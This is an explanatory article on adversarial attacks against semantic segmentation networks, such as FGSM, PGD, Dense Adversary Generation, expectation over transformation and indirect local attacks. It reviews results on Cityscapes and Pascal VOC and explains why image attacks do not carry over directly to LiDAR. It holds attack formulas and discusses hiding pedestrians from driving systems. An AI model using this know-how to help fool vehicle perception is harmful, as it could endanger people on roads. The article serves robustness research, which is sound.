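# Pixel-level adversarial attacks on image segmentation networks, and why they do not carry over directly to LiDAR and other sensors

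## Segmentation networks, small perturbations and laser scans

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label such as road, car or person. Driving systems and medical imaging software use it where a box drawn around an object would be too coarse. Neural networks now do most of this work, and like other image classifiers, they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the pixel values computed to cause errors. Such a perturbation can make most of the labels wrong while the picture looks unchanged to a person. Most of what researchers know about these perturbations comes from camera images. Many self-driving cars also carry laser scanners, whose measurements go to their own segmentation networks, and how much of the camera research applies to those networks is a separate question.

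### From pixels to a label map

Modern segmentation networks descend from a design that Long, Shelhamer and Darrell described in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014). The researchers converted networks that gave a whole photograph one label into networks that take an image of any size and output class scores for every pixel.

A street scene photographed from a car might be 1024 pixels wide and 512 high. With three colour values per pixel, the network's input is about 1.6 million numbers. If the network distinguishes 19 classes, it outputs 19 scores (logits) for each pixel, nearly 10 million numbers in all. Each pixel's label is the class with the highest score, and the grid of these labels is the label map.

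Now pick one pixel on the coat of a pedestrian at the kerb, and suppose that only three classes matter: the scores are 3 for person, 2 for road and 0 for car. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uₖ is the score of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The result is roughly 0.705 for person, 0.259 for road and 0.035 for car, so the label is person. The person score is only one point higher than the road score. If the person score fell by 0.6 and the road score rose by 0.6, this pixel of the pedestrian would be labeled road.

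The pixel's own colour contributes only a little to those scores, which depend on a whole region of the image around the pixel, called the receptive field. This region is 404 pixels across in the version that Long and colleagues built on the VGG16 classifier. An attacker can therefore change the pedestrian's label by altering the pavement, the sky and the parked cars as well as the coat.

### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

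Pixel accuracy is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of all pixels. The other common score, mean intersection over union or mIoU, starts from a separate figure for each class:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For each class, true positives (TP) are the pixels of that class that the network labelled correctly, false positives (FP) are the pixels it wrongly assigned to the class, and false negatives (FN) are the pixels of the class that it missed. The mIoU is the unweighted mean of the per-class IoU scores, so a class with few pixels counts as much as one that fills half the image.

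A toy image of ten pixels shows the difference. Six pixels are road, three are car and one is a distant person. The network gets nine right and labels the person as road.

| Class | True pixels | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6/7 = 0.857 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0/1 = 0 |

Pixel accuracy is 9/10, or 90%. The mIoU is (0.857 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 62%. If the one error had been a road pixel labelled as car, accuracy would still be 90%, but mIoU would be 86%. Real networks show similar gaps. The best network of Long and colleagues scored 90.3% pixel accuracy and 62.7% mIoU on a set of 736 photographs.

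Benchmarks normally add up TP, FP and FN over the entire test set before dividing, rather than averaging scores for single images. The mIoU also depends on how a benchmark treats classes that never occur. If the toy benchmark also listed sky and counted its IoU as zero, the mIoU would drop to 46% with no change in the labels. Long and colleagues corrected one of their own results because an earlier version had included categories missing from the test images in the average.

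mIoU also has blind spots. Within a class, large objects supply most of the pixels, so a network can lose every distant pedestrian and keep a decent score for person if it labels the near ones well. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, added a second score for this reason, one that gives small objects more weight.

Their dataset, Cityscapes, holds street scenes filmed from a car in 50 mostly German cities, with 5,000 finely labelled images and 19 scored classes. Pascal VOC, which Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe, consists of photographs from Flickr, labelled with 20 kinds of object plus background. ADE20K is a varied collection whose benchmark, according to *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016), uses the 150 classes that fill the most pixels, which together cover 92.75% of all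 pixels. Researchers have repeatedly tested attacks on these three datasets, and Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) still used all of them in *TsallisPGD*.

The choice of score matters most on Pascal VOC, where about three quarters of the labelled pixels are background. A network that labelled every pixel as background would reach roughly 75% pixel accuracy but less than 4% mIoU. A difference of a point or two in accuracy means little, because human labels are also inexact. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images agreed on 96% of the pixels.

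### The perturbation budget

An attack adds an array δ to the image x. The array has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, and some rule has to keep those entries small. The usual rule limits the maximum norm, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the size of the largest single entry. The limit is the perturbation budget ε:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Networks generally work with these values divided by 255, so papers write budgets as fractions. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up between 112 and 128. A value of 3 can end up between 0 and 11, because pixel values cannot be negative.

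The rule doesn't limit how many values change, and usually nearly all of them do. It is also only a proxy for invisibility. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tried budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. They found that perturbations become visible at about 4 and called 32 conspicuous. The smallest budget allows changes of only a quarter of a step, which disappear when the image is saved in 8-bit form.

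*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the road score minus the person score at the pedestrian pixel were a weighted sum of the roughly 490,000 colour values in the surrounding 404 × 404 pixels, with each weight about 0.0001 in size. Changing every value by 8/255 in the direction that increases the difference would raise it by 0.0314 × 0.0001 × 490,000, or about 1.5, which is more than the one point needed to turn person into road. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel itself out and shift the difference by a few thousandths. The paper argues that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same arithmetic to apply.

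### FGSM and PGD

To find the favourable directions, the attacker uses the loss function L that the network was trained with, which measures how wrong the output is. The standard choice for segmentation is cross-entropy, the average over all pixels of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to a pixel's correct class. The pedestrian pixel contributes −log 0.705, or 0.35. If its person and road scores were swapped, it would contribute 1.35. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

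The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

- x is the original image and x_adv the attacked one.
- f(x) is the network's output for x, and y is the correct label map.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient, a list with one number for each input value: how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
- sign keeps only the direction of each number, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero).
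- ε is the budget, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full amount allowed.

If the loss were linear in the image, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more, because each pixel value already moves as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph, using a perturbation no bigger than the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

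The loss of a deep network does bend, and a gradient computed at the original image goes stale as the image moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which pulls the result back into the set of allowed images. With a maximum-norm budget the projection is simple clipping, value by value. Take the red value of 120 again, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If its gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would give 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the sign then turns negative, the value moves down again, which a single FGSM step could never do. (The name says descent although the attack climbs, because raising the loss is the same as descending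 on its negative.)

PGD became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied its reliability in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran it on individual images from two small classification datasets, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

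That evidence concerns networks that give one label per image. Plain PGD is much weaker on segmentation networks, because pixels that are already misclassified come to dominate the averaged gradient. The number of steps also matters, since a network that withstands a short attack may fail under a longer one. At a budget of 8/255, the formula that Arnab and colleagues used gives 10 steps, whereas Matyasko and colleagues ran every attack for 300.

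### What the attacker knows and wants

Both formulas use the gradient, which the attacker can compute only with access to the network itself, so these are white-box attacks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that this access is a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers have no gradients. Some send the network many inputs and use the returned scores or labels to estimate useful directions for changing the input. Others train a substitute network, run a white-box attack on it, and hope that the result also works on the real target.

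Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack only has to produce errors, so the pedestrian may become road, car or sky. A targeted attack tries to make the network output a label map the attacker chose beforehand, such as the correct map with the pedestrian replaced by road. For a targeted attack, the chosen map replaces y in the formulas, and the plus sign in front of the step becomes a minus so that the step lowers the loss measured against the chosen map. Targeted success is harder to achieve, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

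### What a laser scanner records

A LiDAR sensor sends out pulses of laser light and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If an echo returns after 200 nanoseconds, the light has covered about 60 metres out and back, and the surface is 30 metres away. In general

d = c · t / 2

where d is the distance, c the speed of light and t the time between pulse and echo. (Some sensors send a continuous beam instead and work out the distance from its phase or frequency.) The sensor also registers the direction of each pulse, and distance plus direction gives a point in space with coordinates x, y and z. The strength of the echo, called intensity, usually goes into the record as well. A typical car-mounted scanner stacks several dozen beams at different vertical angles and sweeps them round in a full circle.

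The sensor emits its own light, so it works at night, when cameras perform poorly. Its data are much sparser than a photograph, though, and Eisl and Halperin (2025) note in *Point Cloud Based Scene Segmentation* that they become sparser still with distance. Segmenting a scan means giving each point one label, and mIoU is calculated as before, with points in place of pixels. Engineers convert the scan into one of three forms before a network processes it. *LiMoE* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for each. A single echo from a point straight ahead of the car, 30 metres away and 1.5 metres below the sensor, can illustrate them.

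**Raw points.** The scan stays a list of points, called a point cloud, in which the entry for this echo is roughly x = 29.96, y = 0, z = −1.5, plus its intensity. The order of the list has no meaning, so the network must give the same answer for any order. PointNet, an early network of this type, processes each point separately and then takes the maximum of each feature over all points, which does not depend on order. Later designs also search for the neighbours of selected points, which preserves fine detail but is slow.

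**Voxels** are the small boxes of a regular 3D grid that divides the space. Dividing each coordinate by the box size and rounding down gives the box number. With 20-centimetre boxes, the echo falls into box (149, 0, −8). Most boxes are empty, so networks save computation by processing only the occupied ones. Points in the same box generally share one label, even if one belongs to a pedestrian's foot and another to the road.

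**Range image.** The scan becomes a picture, with one row per vertical angle and one column per horizontal angle. For a grid W columns wide and H rows high, the cell is

u = ½ · (1 − atan2(y, x)/π) · W

v = (1 − (arcsin(z/d) + φ_down)/φ) · H

Here atan2(y, x) is the horizontal angle of the point, arcsin(z/d) its vertical angle, φ the sensor's full vertical field of view, and φ_down the part of that field below the horizontal. On a grid of 64 × 2048 cells, with a sensor that covers 3 degrees above the horizontal and 25 below, the echo lands in column 1024 and row 13, counting from zero. Each cell commonly stores five numbers: x, y, z, intensity and distance. Points at very different depths can fall into the same cell, and then some are lost.

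Networks often combine these forms, and *DREAM* (2026) counts such hybrids as a fourth family. The range image is the form most like a photograph, similar enough that *RangeSAM* (2025) adapts SAM2, a network built for images, to process it. The labels must then be transferred from the grid back to the full list of points, which *RangeSAM* does by a vote among the seven nearest processed points.

### Transfer and adaptation

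The resemblance between range images and photographs does not by itself show that an attack on one is an attack on the other, because "attack" can mean two things. It can mean a finished perturbation, which is an array of numbers computed for a particular network and input, or the method used to compute it, such as PGD. Using the finished perturbation on a different network or input is called transfer. Adaptation means running the method again on new data, with new gradients and a new result.

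Adapting PGD to another sensor requires only numerical inputs, a loss with a usable gradient, and a set of allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues represented that set with a general symbol in their formula and chose the maximum norm because they were working with images. For a point cloud, the limit could instead be a few centimetres of movement per point. NIST lists LiDAR under image data, whose continuous values suit gradient methods. That grouping makes sense for adapting attacks, but it is not evidence that perturbations transfer from images to LiDAR. A perturbation for a photograph is a grid of colour changes, and a list of coordinates has no colour values to add them to.

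Converting a finished perturbation from one representation to another can weaken it, even within one sensor's data. In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks on a network that takes range images as input. One perturbed the 3D points and then projected them onto the range image. The other ran PGD on the range image directly and lowered the IoU about twice as much. The factor of two is rough, because a limit on moving points is hard to equate with a limit on changing range-image values. Gkillas and colleagues attribute the first attack's weaker effect to the projection, which rounds and distorts the changes.

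## White-box experiments on ordinary image networks

In 2017 several groups adapted gradient attacks from networks that label a whole image to segmentation networks, and tested them on street scenes and Flickr photographs. The groups had full access to the gradients, and the networks had not been trained to resist attacks. The experiments showed that a perturbation too small to notice can change large parts of a label map. The groups also made claims about which network designs are robust, but those claims have held up less well.

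### Hiding pedestrians

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, tried to remove every person from a network's segmentation of Cityscapes scenes while leaving the other labels unchanged. The targeted attack needed a plausible label map without people, so they took the network's output on the clean image and gave each person pixel the class of the nearest non-person pixel. For a pedestrian in front of a house, pixels around the shoulders become building and pixels around the feet become pavement. All other pixels kept their original labels as targets, so the loss also penalised changes outside the people.

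The attack was targeted PGD, with steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale. At a perturbation budget of 10, it ran for only about a dozen steps. The network was an FCN (Long and colleagues' design) built on VGG16, with an IoU of 55.5% on Cityscapes. On average over the validation images, the attack removed the person label from more than 85% of the person pixels and left the labels of more than 97% of the other pixels unchanged.

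For both percentages, the attacked output is compared with the network's output on the clean image, not with human labels, so a pedestrian the network missed on the clean image doesn't count in either. This is the right comparison for measuring the perturbation's effect, but it gives little indication of how many real people a driving system would fail to detect.

Fischer and colleagues then erased the perturbations outside the person pixels and ran the network again. Most of the person pixels still lost their label, although fewer did at small perturbation budgets. They did not recompute the perturbations for this restricted area, so an attack designed for it might have done better.

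The target need not resemble the scene. *Houdini* (2017) gives an example where the target for one Cityscapes image is the correct label map of another. The paper's main contribution is a replacement for the cross-entropy loss. When the attack had to change the network's performance by 50%, perturbations computed with the new loss were about 30% less noticeable than those from the training loss.

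### Dense Adversary Generation

Fischer and colleagues removed one class, but Xie, Wang and colleagues attacked every object in the image at once in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), using an algorithm called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG).

1. For each image, DAG draws a random reshuffling of the classes in which no class keeps its own place. All pixels of a class therefore get the same wrong label. If the draw pairs person with car, the algorithm pushes every person pixel towards car.
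2. DAG runs the network and collects all pixels that still have their correct label. These pixels form the active set.
3. For each active pixel, it computes the gradient of the wrong label's score and subtracts the gradient of the correct label's score. It adds up the results over the active set.
4. It rescales the sum so that the largest entry is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and adds it to the image.
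5. It goes back to step 2 with the changed image, and stops when the active set is empty or after 200 rounds.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

r = Σ ( ∇ₓ u_wrong − ∇ₓ u_correct )

step = 0.5 · r / ‖r‖∞

where u is a class score before the softmax and the sum runs over the active pixels.

The pedestrian pixel has scores of 3 for person, 2 for road and 0 for car. If its assigned wrong label is car, each round of DAG lowers the person score and raises the car score. After some rounds the scores might be 1.9 for person, 2 for road and 1.2 for car. The network now labels the pixel road instead of car, but this is still an error, so the pixel leaves the active set. It returns if a later step changes its label back to person. The wrong labels only set the direction of the steps, so the attack is untargeted in effect. Dropping misclassified pixels from the active set also avoids the problem plain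 PGD has with them, because they no longer contribute to the gradient.

DAG has no fixed perturbation budget. In principle, 200 rounds of 0.5 could move a colour value by 100, but the runs were much shorter, averaging 54 rounds for an FCN built on VGG16 (FCN-VGG) and 32 for one built on the smaller AlexNet. For FCN-VGG, the root-mean-square change per pixel, over all three colours together, was 0.0029 of the full range, or about three quarters of one 8-bit step.

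On 736 Pascal VOC images, the mIoU of FCN-VGG fell from 65.5% to 4.1%. The AlexNet version fell from 48.0% to 4.0%.

These figures show that the attack destroyed object recognition, but pixel accuracy may have stayed fairly high. To keep the implementation simple, Xie and colleagues did not target pixels whose correct label was background, which make up about three quarters of all labelled pixels on Pascal VOC. An mIoU of 4.1% over 21 classes means that the per-class scores add up to about 0.86. Background alone could supply nearly all of that if the scores for the 20 object classes had dropped to almost zero.

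As a control, Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each finished perturbation and added the result to the same image. FCN-VGG scored 65.5%, within 0.02 points of its score on clean images. Shuffling changes the positions of the numbers in the perturbation but not their values, so the largest entry and the average size stay the same. If any disturbance of that size could upset the network, the shuffled version would have lowered the score too.

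This fits the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, because after shuffling only about half the entries still push in the harmful direction, so the entries' effects mostly cancel. A network that withstands random noise can therefore still fail completely under attack, so testing with random noise is no substitute for testing with an attack.

Shuffling destroys both the pattern inside the perturbation and the fit between that pattern and the particular photograph, so this control can't show which of the two matters. Separating them would require applying an intact perturbation to another image. Xie and colleagues did apply perturbations to other networks, where the effect was usually much weaker unless the architectures were closely related.

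### Which architectures held up best

The early attacks targeted only a few networks. Arnab and colleagues compared eight architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, at eight budgets from 0.25 to 32. They used single-step FGSM, an iterative version that amounts to PGD, and a targeted variant of each that pushed pixel predictions towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC for untargeted attacks. The segmentation networks were built on the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet-101. Unlike VGG, ResNet has residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output.

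| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8s, VGG16 | 68.7 | 19.9 | 39.9 | 10.0 |
| FCN8s, ResNet-101 | 68.8 | 32.0 | 42.0 | 14.2 |
| DeepLab v2, VGG16 | 66.9 | 13.9 | 40.3 | 7.6 |
| DeepLab v2, ResNet-101 | 73.3 | 27.7 | 47.3 | 13.1 |
| DeepLab v2 multiscale, ResNet-101 | 73.9 | 39.2 | 55.8 | 20.9 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 75.9 | 29.2 | 51.1 | 7.8 |

The ResNet versions of FCN8s and DeepLab v2 kept higher scores than the VGG versions under each of these attacks. PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images, but it had the highest score in only 2 of the 32 combinations of attack and budget. Network size did not explain the differences either. On Cityscapes, E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of parameters, lost about the same share of its score as Dilated-Net, which has more than 500 megabytes. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that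 small networks were the most vulnerable.

Under FGSM, every network lost at least 9% of its clean score even at the smallest budget, 0.25. Rounding erases changes that small, so this result holds only for an attacker who can give the network unrounded pixel values.

The reliability of these rankings depends on the strength of the attacks. Arnab and colleagues tied the number of PGD steps to the budget, so PGD took only one step at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, which made it identical to FGSM, and two at a budget of 1. On Cityscapes, FGSM with a budget of 16 reduced PSPNet from 74.4% to 2.8%, while 20 steps of PGD only reduced it to 5.7%. PGD can produce any image that FGSM can under the same budget, so it had not found the worst one. Arnab and colleagues called the strength of FGSM on this dataset unexpected and suspected a property of the training data. A simpler explanation is that the iterative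 attack was too weak, in which case the scores in the table are upper limits on robustness.

### Multiscale networks and CRFs

The multiscale DeepLab v2, which performed best in the comparison, processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size. It enlarges the three outputs to a common resolution and takes the most confident prediction at each pixel. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a perturbation computed at one size would lose its effect at another, and tested this with the targeted version of PGD at a budget of 8.

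A perturbation computed for the full-size branch left that branch with 15.5% of its clean score. The half-size branch kept 96.9% on the same images, and the combined network kept 91.9%. But when Arnab and colleagues computed the gradient through all three branches together, the combined network kept just 21.5%. Multiscale processing therefore protects very well when the attacker ignores it, but only slightly when the attack takes it into account. The same happened with an FCN8s trained at one scale and run at three combined scales only at test time, so multiscale training did not cause the effect.

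CRF-RNN, which adds a conditional random field (CRF) to FCN8s as a final processing stage, resisted untargeted attacks clearly better than FCN8s alone. A CRF encourages pixels that are close together or similar in colour to take the same label. Adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise, so the obvious explanation was that the CRF smoothed them out. Arnab and colleagues tested this by making the CRF smooth more strongly, and found that robustness did not improve.

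Confidence did correlate with robustness. The average probability of the predicted class was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is that class's probability. For a correctly labelled pixel, the gradient is −0.009 at 99.1% and −0.048 at 95.2%, about five times larger in magnitude. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient summed over all pixels, so shrinking every pixel's contribution equally would not change the attack. But the contributions shrink unevenly, so the confident pixels, which the attacker most needs to change, presumably have little influence on the sum.

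This is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer gives an attacker the direction they need, but the network is still vulnerable. Arnab and colleagues got around it in two ways. First, they computed the perturbation on plain FCN8s and applied it to CRF-RNN, which did more damage than attacking CRF-RNN directly. Second, they used targeted attacks. The loss against a very unlikely class is large, so its gradient is strong, and CRF-RNN did hardly any better than FCN8s under these attacks.

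Arnab and colleagues still concluded that some designs were inherently robust, and recommended networks like DeepLab v2 for safety-critical uses. Later work with stronger attacks cast doubt on this. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) reduced an undefended modern network's mIoU on Pascal VOC from 77.2% to 0.6% at a budget of 1/255. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that even most networks built to resist attacks are far more sensitive than earlier tests suggested.

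### Preprocessing that seemed to protect

If resizing an image disarms a perturbation, other routine operations might do the same. Arnab and colleagues tried four on the multiscale DeepLab v2, each with random settings that changed from image to image:

- JPEG compression at a quality between 50% and 100%
- Gaussian blur with a width between 0 and 2
- random shifts of up to 30 in the HSV colour space, which describes colours by hue, saturation and brightness
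- conversion to greyscale with random weights for red, green and blue.

On clean images, none of the four transformations changed the IoU by more than about 2 points. On attacked images, they appeared to help a great deal. Dziugaite and colleagues had already found that JPEG compression weakens attacks on image classifiers, and had suggested that it moves an attacked image back towards natural images. Blur and colour shifts also worked in the new experiments, so the effect is unlikely to depend on a special property of JPEG. A perturbation is fitted to one precise input, and almost any change to that input makes it less effective.

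Arnab and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the preprocessing. At each step, the new attack draws several random versions of the operation, computes the gradient through each, and averages them before taking the sign:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign( E[ ∇ₓ L(f(T(xₜ)), y′) ] ) )

T is the random operation, such as a blur of random width, and E is the average over its settings, estimated from ten draws in the experiment. The target y′ is the label map of least likely classes. The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging tends to cancel directions that work for only one blur, leaving those that work for most.

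JPEG needs a workaround because it rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. The attack compresses the image before feeding it to the network, but computes the gradient as if compression had changed nothing, a crude approximation that was good enough.

The next table shows the mIoU of the multiscale DeepLab v2 on Pascal VOC at a budget of 8. Its clean score is 73.9%.

| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack averages over it |
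|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | – |
| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| HSV shifts | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| Random greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 |

JPEG compression appeared to recover 32 of the 58 points lost to the attack, but it recovered only about 4 points against the informed attack. The HSV shifts recovered none, and greyscale conversion left the network performing slightly worse than it did with no preprocessing.

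Keeping the choice of preprocessing secret protects against some perturbations but not others. A perturbation computed for JPEG left 50.0% mIoU when the network converted its input to greyscale instead, but one computed for greyscale was also effective against JPEG, leaving 17.4%. Arnab and colleagues appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, a 19th-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a test has to assume that the attacker knows about the defence.

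In the same experiment, the perturbation computed for JPEG worked better against the network with no preprocessing than the ordinary attack, which was designed for that case. The JPEG perturbation left 11.6%, compared with 15.5% for the ordinary attack. The ordinary attack had again not reached the worst case, even on the network that had come out as the most robust.

### Changing labels from a distance

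All these attacks could alter any part of the image, including the object whose label was supposed to change. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) allowed the attacker to alter the road, buildings and sky, but not the cars and pedestrians whose labels the attack had to change.

The method uses two masks. The perturbation mask M is 1 where the attacker may change pixels and 0 elsewhere. The fooling mask F marks the pixels whose labels should change. In an indirect attack the two do not overlap. PGD then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

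Σ_{j in F} J(y′ⱼ, f(x + M⊙δ)ⱼ) + Σ_{j not in F} J(yⱼ, f(x + M⊙δ)ⱼ)

J is the cross-entropy at a single pixel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the perturbation is zero wherever M is 0. The first sum pushes the pixels of cars and people towards the target y′, the nearest static class, much as in the experiment of Fischer and colleagues. The second sum keeps every other pixel at the label y that it had on the clean image.

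The networks differ mainly in how they use context. A plain FCN passes information between neighbouring locations. PSPNet also averages features over large areas of the image and copies the result to every location. PSANet and DANet compute connections between each location and all the others. DRN spaces out the pixels that each filter samples so that the filter covers a wider area, and U-Net shrinks the image to a coarse summary before enlarging it again.

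The table shows the percentage of pixels on people and vehicles that took the target label, for 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the area. In the "any static pixel" column, the attacker could change everything except people and vehicles, with a budget of about 0.01 of the full range, or 2.5 steps out of 255. In the columns to its right, the changed pixels also had to be a minimum distance from people and vehicles. The U-Net row and the perturbation sizes come from the paper's supplement.

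| Network | Clean mIoU | Any static pixel | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 64 | 56 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 67 | 79 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 73 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 72 | 85 | 71 | 65 | 47 |
| U-Net | 34 | 76 | 70 | 60 | 47 |

A small perturbation of the static surroundings caused PSPNet to relabel 85% of these pixels and FCN to relabel 29%. Both networks were built on the same ResNet, so the difference must come largely from the layers added on top of it.

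Nakka and Salzmann describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but the runs with a minimum distance used changes of between a quarter and a half of the full colour range, which anyone would notice. The distance results show how far influence can travel through a network, but they are not evidence that an invisible change to a wall can erase a pedestrian 100 pixels away.

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, because the context that makes them accurate also carries perturbations over long distances. Their results support the role of context more than the role of accuracy, since a network can use distant context, and be vulnerable through it, without being accurate. Their U-Net reached just 34% mIoU on clean images, far below FCN, yet it was almost as easy to attack from a distance as PSANet.

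A large receptive field alone does not make a network vulnerable to distant perturbations. Even the VGG16 version of FCN has a receptive field of 404 pixels, so it can use image content about 200 pixels away. Yet none of FCN's labels changed when the attacker had to stay 100 pixels away. Distant pixels presumably have very little influence on FCN's output, whereas PSPNet and PSANet have direct routes for information from them.

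An attacker might also want to disturb as little of the scene as possible, so Nakka and Salzmann divided the static area into patches and added a penalty that drives the perturbation in whole patches to zero. They kept the patches that mattered most and re-optimised the perturbation within them. With 95% of the static area untouched, PSANet still gave 44% of the pixels on people and vehicles their target label, while FCN gave 1%. The largest change in the PSANet patches averaged about 0.14 of the full range, or 36 steps out of 255.

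Local attacks of this kind also evaded a detection method proposed by Xiao and colleagues, which runs a network on overlapping crops of an image and checks whether the predictions agree. On PSANet, this method scored 0.90 against whole-image attacks but 0.50 against the patches, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. Nakka and Salzmann's own detector, which compares the network's internal features with typical values for each class, scored 1.00 against both. However, the attacks in that comparison were not designed to evade the detector, and JPEG compression had also looked convincing against attacks that were not designed to get around it.

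### What a successful attack proves

A successful white-box attack proves that a specific network fails on a specific image within a specific budget, and anyone with the network can check the result. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one may exist. This is the main argument for giving the tester every advantage. Nakka and Salzmann explicitly argue that a defence has to hold against the strongest attacks, so researchers need to know what those attacks can do.

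Such an attack may be hard to carry out on a working system. The experiments assume that the attacker has the network's weights, which is somewhat realistic because Nakka and Salzmann point to methods for building a close copy of a deployed network. But the attacker must also change the image's pixel values after the camera records it and before the network reads it. Someone with that much control over a car's computer could probably do harm in simpler ways.

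Time is another obstacle, because DAG computes a separate perturbation for each photograph, and a camera on a moving car produces many new images a second. Against FCN-VGG, DAG needed an average of 54 rounds per photograph, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network.

Painting the perturbation onto the scene would avoid having to break into the computer. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that a small sticker on a static surface could make cars and pedestrians disappear from the network's output, but they tested this only by changing pixels in stored images. On a real street, the pattern would appear larger or smaller as the car moved, and perturbations computed for DeepLab v2 at half size did no measurable damage to it at full size. Light, viewing angle and the camera's processing would also alter the pattern. An attacker can use EOT to prepare a perturbation for such changes,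 but only for those they anticipate. Fischer and colleagues left open whether such attacks work in the physical world, and these digital experiments do not answer that question.

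## Why one perturbation struggles to flip every pixel

An attack on an image classifier has to change one label, but an attack on a segmentation network has to change the label of every pixel with a single perturbation, which means 524,288 labels for a 1024 × 512 street scene. Plain PGD is weak at this, and much of that weakness comes from its cross-entropy loss. The pixels compete for one perturbation, and the loss gives the most weight to pixels that are already misclassified. Since 2022, researchers have proposed a series of losses that give more weight to the other pixels.

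### Pixels compete for the same input values

PGD moves each colour value according to the sign of the loss gradient. For a network with N pixels, the chain rule splits that gradient into one contribution per pixel, which is where Croce and colleagues begin their analysis:

∇ₓ L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂uᵢₖ) · ∇ₓ uᵢₖ

- ℓᵢ is the loss at pixel i, and uᵢₖ is that pixel's score for class k.
- ∂ℓᵢ/∂uᵢₖ is how fast the pixel's loss rises with the score. It depends only on the loss function and the pixel's current scores.
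- ∇ₓ uᵢₖ is how the score responds to each colour value of the image. It depends on the network.

The contributions can have opposite signs. Suppose that raising one blue value by a single step would raise the loss at two pixels by 0.2 and 0.3 and lower it at a third by 0.9. The sum is −0.4, so PGD lowers the blue value. This raises the loss at the third pixel but reduces it at the other two.

Neighbouring pixels have receptive fields hundreds of pixels wide that overlap almost completely, so nearly every entry of the gradient adds up contributions from many pixels' losses. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, but the size of each contribution affects that sign. Multiplying one pixel's loss by a positive number can therefore change the perturbation. It would change nothing if no two pixels depended on the same input values, because each pixel could then have its own piece of the perturbation.

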